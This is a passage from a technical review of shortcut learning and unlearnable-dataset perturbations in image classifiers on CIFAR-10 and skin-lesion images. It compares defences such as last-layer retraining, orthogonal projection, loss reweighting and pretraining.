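For both kinds of noise, the new layer adds almost nothing, which suggests that at its best moment the network was already using what it had learned about the pictures. For Regions-4, the new layer adds about 24 points. Random features would have given about half of that gain, but the rest is evidence that the network learned something about the pictures that it did not use. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from separate experiments.

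When a ResNet-18 is trained on noise that raises the loss, by contrast, its features keep improving as training continues. The trained network does worse than chance on clean images, but it reaches nearly 70% accuracy when given a new last layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the noise imitating real features of other classes, which the network has to learn in order to use the noise.

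The gradients give a clue to why learning about the pictures stops so early. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* compares the gradient of the loss on marked images, g_m, with the gradient on clean versions of the same images, g_c. A training step of size η on the marked images changes the loss on the clean ones by about

−η g_c · g_m

After ten epochs of training on marked data, the two gradients were nearly at right angles for every method tested. Their dot product is then close to zero, so learning from a marked image barely helps the network classify the clean version. This explains why the network stops improving on clean images, but not why it loses features it already had.

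### Are the features a by-product of the patch?

A network that learns to read a patch may develop edge and colour filters that also help with pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck. They trained one network on the digits alone, then gave it a new last layer to tell cars from trucks. It reached 61.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of digit and vehicle, where guessing would give about 50%. A network trained on the full images, with the digit always matching the vehicle, did about equally well, so it had learned little or nothing about vehicles that it couldn't have learned from the digits.

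When the lower half instead showed a handwritten 7 or 9, the network trained on the full images reached about 99%, compared with 92.5% for the network trained only on the upper digits. The network trained on the full images had therefore learned about the lower half as well.

The CIFAR-10 experiments lack a similar control. Comparing the trained network's features with random ones shows that training on marked images helped, but not whether the pictures were necessary. A network trained on the patches alone would be a better baseline.

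Kirichenko and colleagues' most encouraging result under perfect correlation came from coloured digits. They grouped the ten digits into five classes and gave each class its own colour. On the hardest combination of class and colour, a small network's accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer raised it to 77.3%. A network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 94.5%. They concluded that a new last layer works well if the shortcut sometimes fails in training, or if the object isn't much harder to learn than the shortcut. Class-wise patches on photographs usually meet neither condition.

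### Why the new layer still responds to the shortcut

Even when the features contain enough information about the object, a single feature may respond to both the object and the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace this to global average pooling, the step in many convolutional networks that averages each feature over all positions in the image.

Suppose that a feature responds to both a red square and fur, and that the network computes it at 16 positions. The square produces a response of 8 at one position, and the fur produces a response of 1 at eight positions. Both average 0.5 over the 16 positions, so the last layer can't use this feature to tell them apart. It can't reduce the feature's weight to ignore the square without also responding less to the fur.

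Chew and Wang measured how much a network relied on each part of images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class in 95% of the training images. They replaced the photograph and then the digit, and recorded how much each replacement changed the network's output. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in the original network and 81.6% after they trained a new last layer. In a network trained with uninformative digits, it accounted for 95.6%.

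They then replaced the averaging with a small module that learns which positions to use for each image. Training this module together with the last layer raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. On coloured digits, where the shortcut and the object occupy the same pixels, the module did no better than a new last layer alone. The approach might therefore help with a square in a corner, but probably not with noise that covers the whole image.

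Both methods need images in which the shortcut is absent or at least less reliable. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new last layer brought no improvement if the shortcut was as common in the new images as in the original training set. On a fully marked dataset, a new last layer fitted to held-back images would learn to rely on the patches again.

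### Projecting the patch out of the training images

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also developed a way to remove class-wise patches from training images without having any clean ones. Their method, orthogonal projection, treats a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers and works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the marked images. Its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
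2. Split the matrix into two factors, W = QR. This is a QR decomposition. The ten columns of Q have length 1, are at right angles to each other, and span the same directions as the columns of W.
3. Replace each image x with x_r = x − QQᵀx. The product Qᵀx measures how much of each direction the image contains, and subtracting QQᵀx removes that part.
4. Train a new network on the resulting images with the original labels.

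Suppose that a clean image has three pixel values, (5, 2, 7), and that the patch adds 3 to the first, which gives (8, 2, 7). If the linear classifier has found the direction (1, 0, 0), the projection turns both versions into (0, 2, 7), which removes the original first value along with the patch.

The same holds for any class-wise patch d_y that lies within the directions in Q. In that case QQᵀd_y = d_y, and therefore

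(I − QQᵀ)(x + d_y) = (I − QQᵀ)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. Marked and clean images become identical. Ten patches span at most ten directions, however complicated they look, so removing ten of the 3,072 can be enough.

The linear classifier finds those directions because the patch accumulates in its weights during training. Each update adds a multiple of the marked image x + d_y to the weights for its class. The pictures differ and partly cancel out, while the patch is always the same. The learned weights closely resemble the original blocks and single pixels. Training the linear classifier for longer often gave worse results, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suspect overfitting.

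A simpler idea is to subtract the average image of each class, since it also contains the patch. This left accuracy at only 13.1% for Yu's block perturbations and 12.6% for the single pixel. If μ_y is the average clean picture of class y, the subtraction gives

(x + d_y) − (μ_y + d_y) = x − μ_y

The old patch disappears, but every image of the class now carries the pattern −μ_y, which is a new class-wise mark. The subtraction also requires the label, so nobody can apply it to an image of unknown class. Projection treats all images the same way, so it doesn't have this problem.

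### Which patches the projection removes

The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training and orthogonal projection for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Orthogonal projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 94.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.0 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
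| One pixel | 15.4 | 11.8 | 87.9 |
| Regions-4 | 10.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Yu's block perturbations | 25.8 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.6 | 85.6 | 65.2 |
| One pixel plus error-minimising noise | 20.1 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.9 | 87.1 | 25.8 |
| Noise that raises the loss | 8.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.8 | 84.1 | 13.0 |

Projection restores accuracy to 86.9–90.4% for all four class-wise patches. With both kinds of class-wise noise, the network does about as well as one trained on unmarked images projected the same way. The pictures were therefore intact under the noise, and the original networks failed because the noise gave them an easier cue. Projection also removes the single pixel, which adversarial training can't do, and it takes little more computation than ordinary training.

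Sample-wise noise is harder to remove. A linear classifier can correctly classify every image with sample-wise error-minimising noise, yet projection raises accuracy to only 65.2%. The ten directions can separate the classes by capturing some difference between them, but to erase the noise they would have to contain all 50,000 patterns, which can extend in many other directions. Projection probably works on Yu's perturbations because they cluster around one corner per class.

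Autoregressive noise survives projection because a linear classifier can hardly detect it. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives this weakness as its reason for using nonlinear image changes instead. The more recent FUSE marks by Cai and colleagues, which depend on the individual image, also withstand projection, leaving accuracy at 10.5%. Their paper's projection results for four older methods are identical to those from 2023, so they don't count as a second measurement.

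For CIFAR-100, the projection removes only 100 directions, or 3.3% of the total, but it cut accuracy with unmarked images from 74.1% to 26.8%. On unmarked images, the linear classifier finds directions that help to distinguish the objects, and the projection then removes them. Accuracy was higher with marked images, at 51.2% for class-wise random noise and 41.8% for class-wise error-minimising noise, probably because the linear classifier's weights pointed mainly towards the patches. Adversarial training did better in both cases, at 58.8% and 60.3% respectively.

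Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, with unmarked CIFAR-10 images, projection lowered accuracy much more for a vision transformer than for ResNet-18. The transformer's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 74.1%. With class-wise patches, it reached between 67.2% and 76.0%.

### Coloured patches in images of skin lesions

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a public collection of skin images containing coloured calibration patches that nobody had added to mislead a network. The collection has 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign lesions. The patches appear in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. In this collection, a patch therefore always indicates a benign lesion, but a network has to recognise more than half of the benign lesions without one.

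The experiment used a VGG-16 already trained on photographs, with its convolutional layers frozen, and trained only the final classification layers. Training on the patched images couldn't change the image features, so any reliance on the patches had to come from how the final layers used those features.

Nauta and colleagues removed the patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills a chosen area with realistic-looking skin. They also copied patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. Finally, they inpainted the patches in all the training images and trained a new classifier. The table shows the share of correct answers.

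| Test images | Original classifier (%) | New classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Malignant | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1 | 51.2 |

Removing the patch made the original classifier change its answer from benign to malignant for 21.1% of the images. Inserting one changed 69.5% of its answers for malignant lesions to benign. This is the more dangerous error, since a patient with cancer could go untreated. The coloured squares that marked only some of the dog images also had a larger effect when inserted than when removed.

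Removing the patches changed only 0.6% of the new classifier's answers, but this may make inpainting look more successful than it was. In training, inpainted skin appeared only in benign images, so it could have become a new shortcut. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of images that had never had patches, the share of malignant lesions that the new classifier recognised fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, while the original classifier's share fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. They saw no strong bias in these results, but the new classifier's larger fall would be expected if it had learned a weak link between inpainting and benign lesions. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training set, which could break that link.

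The new classifier had never seen a patch in training, but inserting one into malignant images still changed 33.5% of its answers. Inpainting the same areas had much less effect, so the covered skin doesn't explain these changes. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds unreliably to patches because they are unfamiliar. If so, part of the original classifier's response to patches might also have been unrelated to the link between patches and benign lesions.

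## Does retraining remove the shortcut, and does pretraining prevent it?

Fitting a new last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A developer can instead retrain every layer, and the result depends mostly on the images used. The developer can start again from random parameters on the same marked images, continue training on clean images, or continue on counterexamples, which carry the patch of a class they don't belong to. With pretraining, the network learns to recognise objects before it trains on any marked images.

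### Starting again on the same marked images

Retraining from scratch on the same images brings the shortcut back, because it discards only the parameters and leaves the patch in the images. In the cats-and-dogs example, both weights restart at zero and grow exactly as before, until the patch again supplies nine tenths of the margin.

Retraining a network from different random starting values makes little difference. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* showed that even a linear model can sort the added patterns by class, so any new network can learn this easy cue. Wu and colleagues trained twelve networks on images with one pixel changed, and all of them failed on clean images.

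Retraining from scratch helps only if the developer also changes the images or the training procedure, for example by projecting out the patch or using stronger augmentation.

### Further training on clean images

When the margin reaches 4 in the cats-and-dogs example, the patch has a weight of 1.2 and the animal a weight of 0.4. If training continues on clean images, the patch is absent, so its weight gets no error signal and stays at 1.2 while the animal's weight grows. If the animal's weight reaches 2, the classifier gives the right class a probability of 88% on a clean image, but only 17% on an image with the wrong patch. It therefore passes a removal test but still fails a swap test. Weight decay would shrink the patch's weight, but slowly.

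*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports a similar problem in real networks. The experimenters used backdoor patterns to plant a bias in a network's original training data, then continued training the network on a new task. Marking just a few of the original images could be enough for the bias to carry over. In some settings, the bias carried over even after they had explicitly removed it from the new images.

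### Further training on counterexamples

A counterexample produces an error signal for the patch itself. For a cat with the dog patch, the margin is w_animal − 3w_patch, and the weights change at the rates

dw_patch/dt = −3r and dw_animal/dt = r

With the patch's weight at 1.2 and the animal's at 0.4, the margin is −3.2 and the error signal r is 0.96, close to its maximum. The patch's weight falls three times as fast as the animal's rises, and it reaches zero when the animal's weight is 0.8. If every further image had the wrong patch, the patch's weight would become negative, and the classifier would learn the reverse shortcut. Retraining therefore needs to mix counterexamples with other images.

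In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues directly compared counterexamples with clean images. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel square on every automobile image. Shortcut sensitivity is the share of predictions for other classes that change when the square is added. It was 0.335 for this network and 0.012 for its clean twin, a copy saved before the square was introduced.

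The team required the square's brightness to raise sensitivity by at least 0.30 in preliminary runs while keeping accuracy on clean automobiles at 40% or more. The network they tried to correct therefore relied on the square heavily but not completely.

They then trained this network for five more epochs, each with 5,000 replayed training images and k extra images. About half of the extra images came from other classes and had the square but kept their true labels. The rest were clean automobiles. With k = 50, about 25 images had the square, or 0.5% of each epoch. One control used the same 50 images without the square, and another used 50 random images. The table shows how much each treatment lowered shortcut sensitivity, averaged over five networks with three repeats each.

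| Extra images (k) | Counterexamples and clean automobiles | Same images without the square | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

The number of extra images made almost no difference in the controls, so their improvement probably came from the replayed images. But with counterexamples, sensitivity fell further as k rose, from about 0.10 at k = 50 to 0.06 at k = 200. The latter is still about five times the clean twin's sensitivity.

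Accuracy on clean automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% at k = 50. In the main experiments by Zhang's team, it was about 90% before networks trained on the square. Some of the recovery may have come from the clean automobiles among the extra and replayed images. The team reports no automobile accuracy for the controls, so it isn't clear how much the counterexamples contributed.

The difference in sensitivity is more certain. At k = 50, counterexamples did better in all five networks than the same images without the square. The p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, the lowest possible with five pairs in the one-sided test the team used. The treatment never lowered the clean twin's overall accuracy by more than one percentage point.

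The experiment marked only one class, which made correction easier. The network had learned the other nine classes from clean images throughout, and it had learned to recognise clean automobiles before the square was added. A network trained from scratch with a patch on every class has learned much less about the objects themselves. Twenty-five counterexamples might make it rely less on the patches, but would hardly be enough for it to learn to recognise ten kinds of object.

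The experimenters also knew exactly what the patch looked like and where it was. They tested sensitivity with the same square in the same corner, so we don't know whether the correction would carry over to a square elsewhere. Zhang's team limits its conclusions to errors that someone has already identified.

If a single original image leaks, someone could recover an added class-wise pattern by subtracting the original from its marked version. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* gives this as a reason for using a different perturbation for every image. Anyone who has the pattern can subtract it from all the training images of that class and retrain from scratch, so counterexamples are most useful for repairing a network that is expensive to retrain.

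### Giving less weight to images that are too easy

Developers can also try to weaken a shortcut without knowing the patch. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, start from the idea that a hard problem such as object recognition is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very small network can classify an image confidently, the image probably contains a shortcut. Their method has three steps:

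1. Train a small network on the suspect data. It has one convolutional layer with four filters and a classification layer, with no nonlinear function in between, so its class scores are just weighted sums of pixel values.
2. Give each training image the weight w_i = 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct class.
3. Train a large network from scratch, using these weights in the loss for each batch of images:

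L = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose a batch has three marked images with p = 0.99 and seven unmarked ones with p = 0.6. Each marked image gets a weight of 0.01 and each unmarked one gets 0.4, so the marked images together get 0.03 / 2.83, or about 1% of the total weight, instead of the 30% they would get with equal weights.

Dagaev's team tested the method on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and marked 30% of the training images in each class. One mark was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The other was a faint noise pattern for each class. After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 did very well on images with the right mark and badly on images with the wrong one. When it was trained with the weights, its accuracy was similarly high on images with the right mark, the wrong mark and no mark. A VGG-11 showed the same pattern.

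The first network needs to be small. Using only the weights, a simple statistical classifier told marked from unmarked images with 91.5% accuracy for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise. With weights from a large network, it got 70.0% for both, the same as calling every image unmarked. A large network becomes confident about ordinary photographs too, so its weights don't single out the marked ones. Training with those weights lowered accuracy on unmarked images and gave less protection against wrong marks.

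A small network can also classify some unmarked images correctly, and the method gives those images less weight too. Dagaev and colleagues found that the benefit tended to be smaller for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart. They suggest that for frogs and ships, for example, the small network may have learned something besides the mark. If it had learned that ships are usually surrounded by blue, the method would give typical ships little weight and unusual ones a lot. It is debatable whether blue water is a legitimate cue for a ship, and the method does not distinguish legitimate cues from shortcuts. The team acknowledges that no simple procedure guarantees the right size for the small network.

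The method can't help when every image is marked, because the small network then becomes confident about all of them. If every weight is 0.01, dividing by their sum gives each image the same share, as in ordinary training. When only 30% of images are marked, networks usually still learn to classify clean images well, so the method mainly prevents the mark from acting as a trigger.

Dagaev's team also proposes comparing the two networks to detect a shortcut, and treats a small gap in accuracy as a warning. On handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class, a linear model reached 97.0% and a ResNet-56 reached 99.9%. But on ordinary digits they reached 90.8% and 99.6%, which is also a fairly small gap, so the comparison is less informative when the task is easy.

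### Can a network that recognises objects still switch to the patch?

Malhotra and Bowers tested whether earlier training protects a network from learning the shortcut. They took a VGG-16 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Once it had learned to classify these, they continued training on the same images with one pixel tied to each class.

The network switched to relying entirely on the pixel. Its accuracy was nearly 100% with the right pixel, 0% with swapped pixels and close to chance with no pixel. Malhotra and Bowers describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it learns something new. They mention but didn't test a known remedy, which discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for the earlier task.

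Wu and colleagues report the same outcome for a ResNet-18 that had learned clean CIFAR-10 before training on one-pixel images. They give no accuracy or learning rate for this test, so it adds little beyond a second example.

Complete forgetting is surprising. If the cats-and-dogs classifier starts with an animal weight of 4 and a patch weight of 0, its error signal is only 1.8%, so the patch's weight grows slowly, and nothing lowers the animal's weight. The idea that training settles on a nearby solution doesn't explain the result either, since the network that forgot already had a good solution when the pixel appeared. Real networks use the same parameters for many features, so learning the pixel may have damaged features that recognised objects, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone.

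Forgetting was less severe in *Stable but Wrong*. After 20 to 50 epochs with the faint square, Zhang's networks still recognised 57.8% to 61.9% of clean automobiles on average, down from about 90%. Results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18.5 points.

### How pretraining weakens faint noise

Two papers from 2026 suggest that pretraining protects networks from many unlearnable datasets. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues trained all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on images marked with changes of at most 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. "Game-based noise" comes from a generator trained in competition with a classifier.

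| Training images | From scratch (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | – | 84.1 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 |
| Yu's block perturbations | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| Game-based noise | 13.3 | 23.2 |

Pretraining raised accuracy for every kind of noise, but by very different amounts. The ranking of the noise types also depends on the network. With a pretrained ResNet-50, accuracy was 71.4% for game-based noise and 57.5% for error-minimising noise. Training on unmarked images gave 84.1%, well below the about 94% that a ResNet-18 usually reaches from scratch, so the training method wasn't ideal for CIFAR-10 even without noise.

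The networks seem to have learned from the marked photographs themselves. When Li's team trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on only the unmarked tenth of a dataset, its accuracy was 67.6%. Adding the other nine tenths, which carried error-minimising noise, raised this to 77.3%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points. In a similar experiment in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, a network trained from scratch gained only 2.6 points. The pretrained network may have gained more partly because it started from a lower accuracy and had more room to improve.

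What the network learned earlier also matters. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% after pretraining on ImageNet and 48.6% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, but only 28.3% after pretraining on house numbers. Accuracy also fell steadily as Li's team replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. Both results suggest that the protection comes from features that help to recognise objects, and that prior training alone is of limited use.

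### Freezing the early layers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* looks at networks in which some pretrained layers are frozen and the rest train on marked images. A ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.9% with the first two blocks frozen and 43.2% with the last two frozen. With autoregressive noise, the figures were 79.3% and 12.4%. Li's team likewise found that freezing an early block raised accuracy for several kinds of noise, while freezing a late one lowered it.

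The paper's results for a network with no frozen layers are the same as its results for training from scratch, so they don't show how an unfrozen pretrained network would perform. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of pretraining. Li's results are better evidence that pretraining helps even when every layer can change.

The proposed explanation is that frozen early layers filter out the noise. Natural photographs consist mostly of broad changes in brightness, and the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to these. The noise has relatively more fine detail. To measure how much of it passes through, the experimenters calculated

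‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

where Φ(x) is the list of features that a layer computes for the image x, and δ is the noise. This ratio grew from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch on marked images, but it stayed much smaller in pretrained networks with frozen early layers. The cosine similarity between the features of marked and clean images was above 0.98 in the early layers of the pretrained networks, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

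Even at a similarity of 0.98, two feature vectors of equal length can differ by 20% of that length (√(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2). If the difference is similar across a whole class, later layers could learn to use it as a cue. This may be why error-minimising noise still lowered accuracy considerably from the 90.5% that the same network reached on unmarked images with its first two blocks frozen.

The experimenters tested the explanation by pretraining networks in a way that forces the early layers to help with classification. They attached small classifiers to these layers and added their losses to the main one. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose from 57.7% after ordinary pretraining to 72.0% with the added losses, and to 80.6% when they gave those losses more weight.

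Fixed layers can only filter out marks they barely respond to. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers built Gabor filters into a VGG-16, which made a single pixel almost invisible to the network. Nauta's skin-lesion classifier had frozen convolutional layers but still learned to rely on large coloured patches. In *Feature blindness*, a network that had learned to favour shape still switched to a more reliable cue.

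### Do the older and newer findings conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Earlier training | Mark | Learning rate | Frozen layers | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | One pixel per class | 0.00001 | None | Near 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint square on automobiles | 0.001 | None | 58–62% of automobiles after 20 or more epochs |
| ImageNet | Error-minimising noise | 0.001 | None | 61.8% |
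| ImageNet | Error-minimising noise | Not reported | First two blocks | 64.9% |

A high learning rate probably doesn't explain why the network in the first row forgot the objects. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between optimisers, but Malhotra and Bowers used one 100 times lower than Li's team did, which should have preserved more of what their network had learned. Frozen layers don't explain the difference either, because Li's networks kept much of their accuracy even with no layers frozen.

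The type of mark is a more promising explanation. A single-pixel mark can change that pixel's value by the full range, while the noise in both 2026 papers changes each value by at most 8/255. Neither paper tests single-pixel marks.

But strength can't be the whole explanation. Malhotra and Bowers trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on class-wise noise that changed each pixel by at most four brightness steps, half the usual limit, and the networks still relied on it completely. Their images had 50,176 pixels instead of 1,024, which gives a network many more places to detect a faint pattern.

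Malhotra and Bowers also used the same noise for every image in a class, whereas Yu's block perturbations vary within a class, as error-minimising noise often does. A pretrained network may be able to ignore a faint cue that varies but not one that is always the same. Random crops and flips could also matter because they move the mark, and Malhotra and Bowers don't mention using them.

The results are therefore compatible. Pretraining weakens the effect of many kinds of faint noise, but it doesn't reliably stop a network from learning a constant patch. A direct test would be to train the same pretrained network on images with a single-pixel mark, coloured blocks or sample-wise noise, using several learning rates for each.

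### Patches designed to withstand pretraining

Both 2026 papers also propose marks that keep more of their effect on pretrained networks. *When Priors Backfire* proposes BAIT, a class-wise noise that pushes a pretrained network towards a wrong class. After training on CIFAR-10 images with this noise, a ResNet-18 reached only 14.4% accuracy if it had been pretrained on ImageNet and 10.2% if it was trained from scratch.

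Using a pretrained network to make the noise isn't enough. When Li's team remade error-minimising noise with a pretrained source network, accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%. The choice of wrong classes matters more. BAIT starts with the wrong class that has the highest predicted probability, then uses random classes, and finally uses the class with the lowest. Accuracy was 23.7% with only the first stage, 20.6% with two and 14.4% with all three.

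BAIT also works on networks with other pretraining, with accuracy of 20.6% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 9.8% after pretraining on house numbers. But heavy JPEG compression largely removes the noise. Accuracy was 17.1% at a quality of 50 and 68.1% at a quality of 10, close to the 74.0% for unmarked images compressed the same way. BAIT also shares the main weakness of other marks, since accuracy was 71.9% when a tenth of the images were unmarked.

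The method in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, makes different noise for each image. It tries to get the noise past the early layers by optimising it on a source network whose early features resemble those of a fixed reference network. While the source network trains, a penalty compares which features tend to be active together in the two networks:

R = ‖G(marked image) − G(clean image)‖²

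G is a table of these joint activations, calculated with the source network for the marked image and with the reference network for the clean one. The noise is then adjusted only to lower the classification loss.

On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen early layers to 33.0%, compared with 65.2% for error-minimising noise. Accuracy rose to between 45% and 55% when the experimenters pretrained the network with the additional classifiers on its early layers.

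The same paper warns against designing noise for one set of pretrained parameters. Noise made this way held accuracy to 28% on a network with those parameters, but only to 45% or more on networks with other pretrained parameters. People who publish photographs rarely know which pretrained network someone will use.
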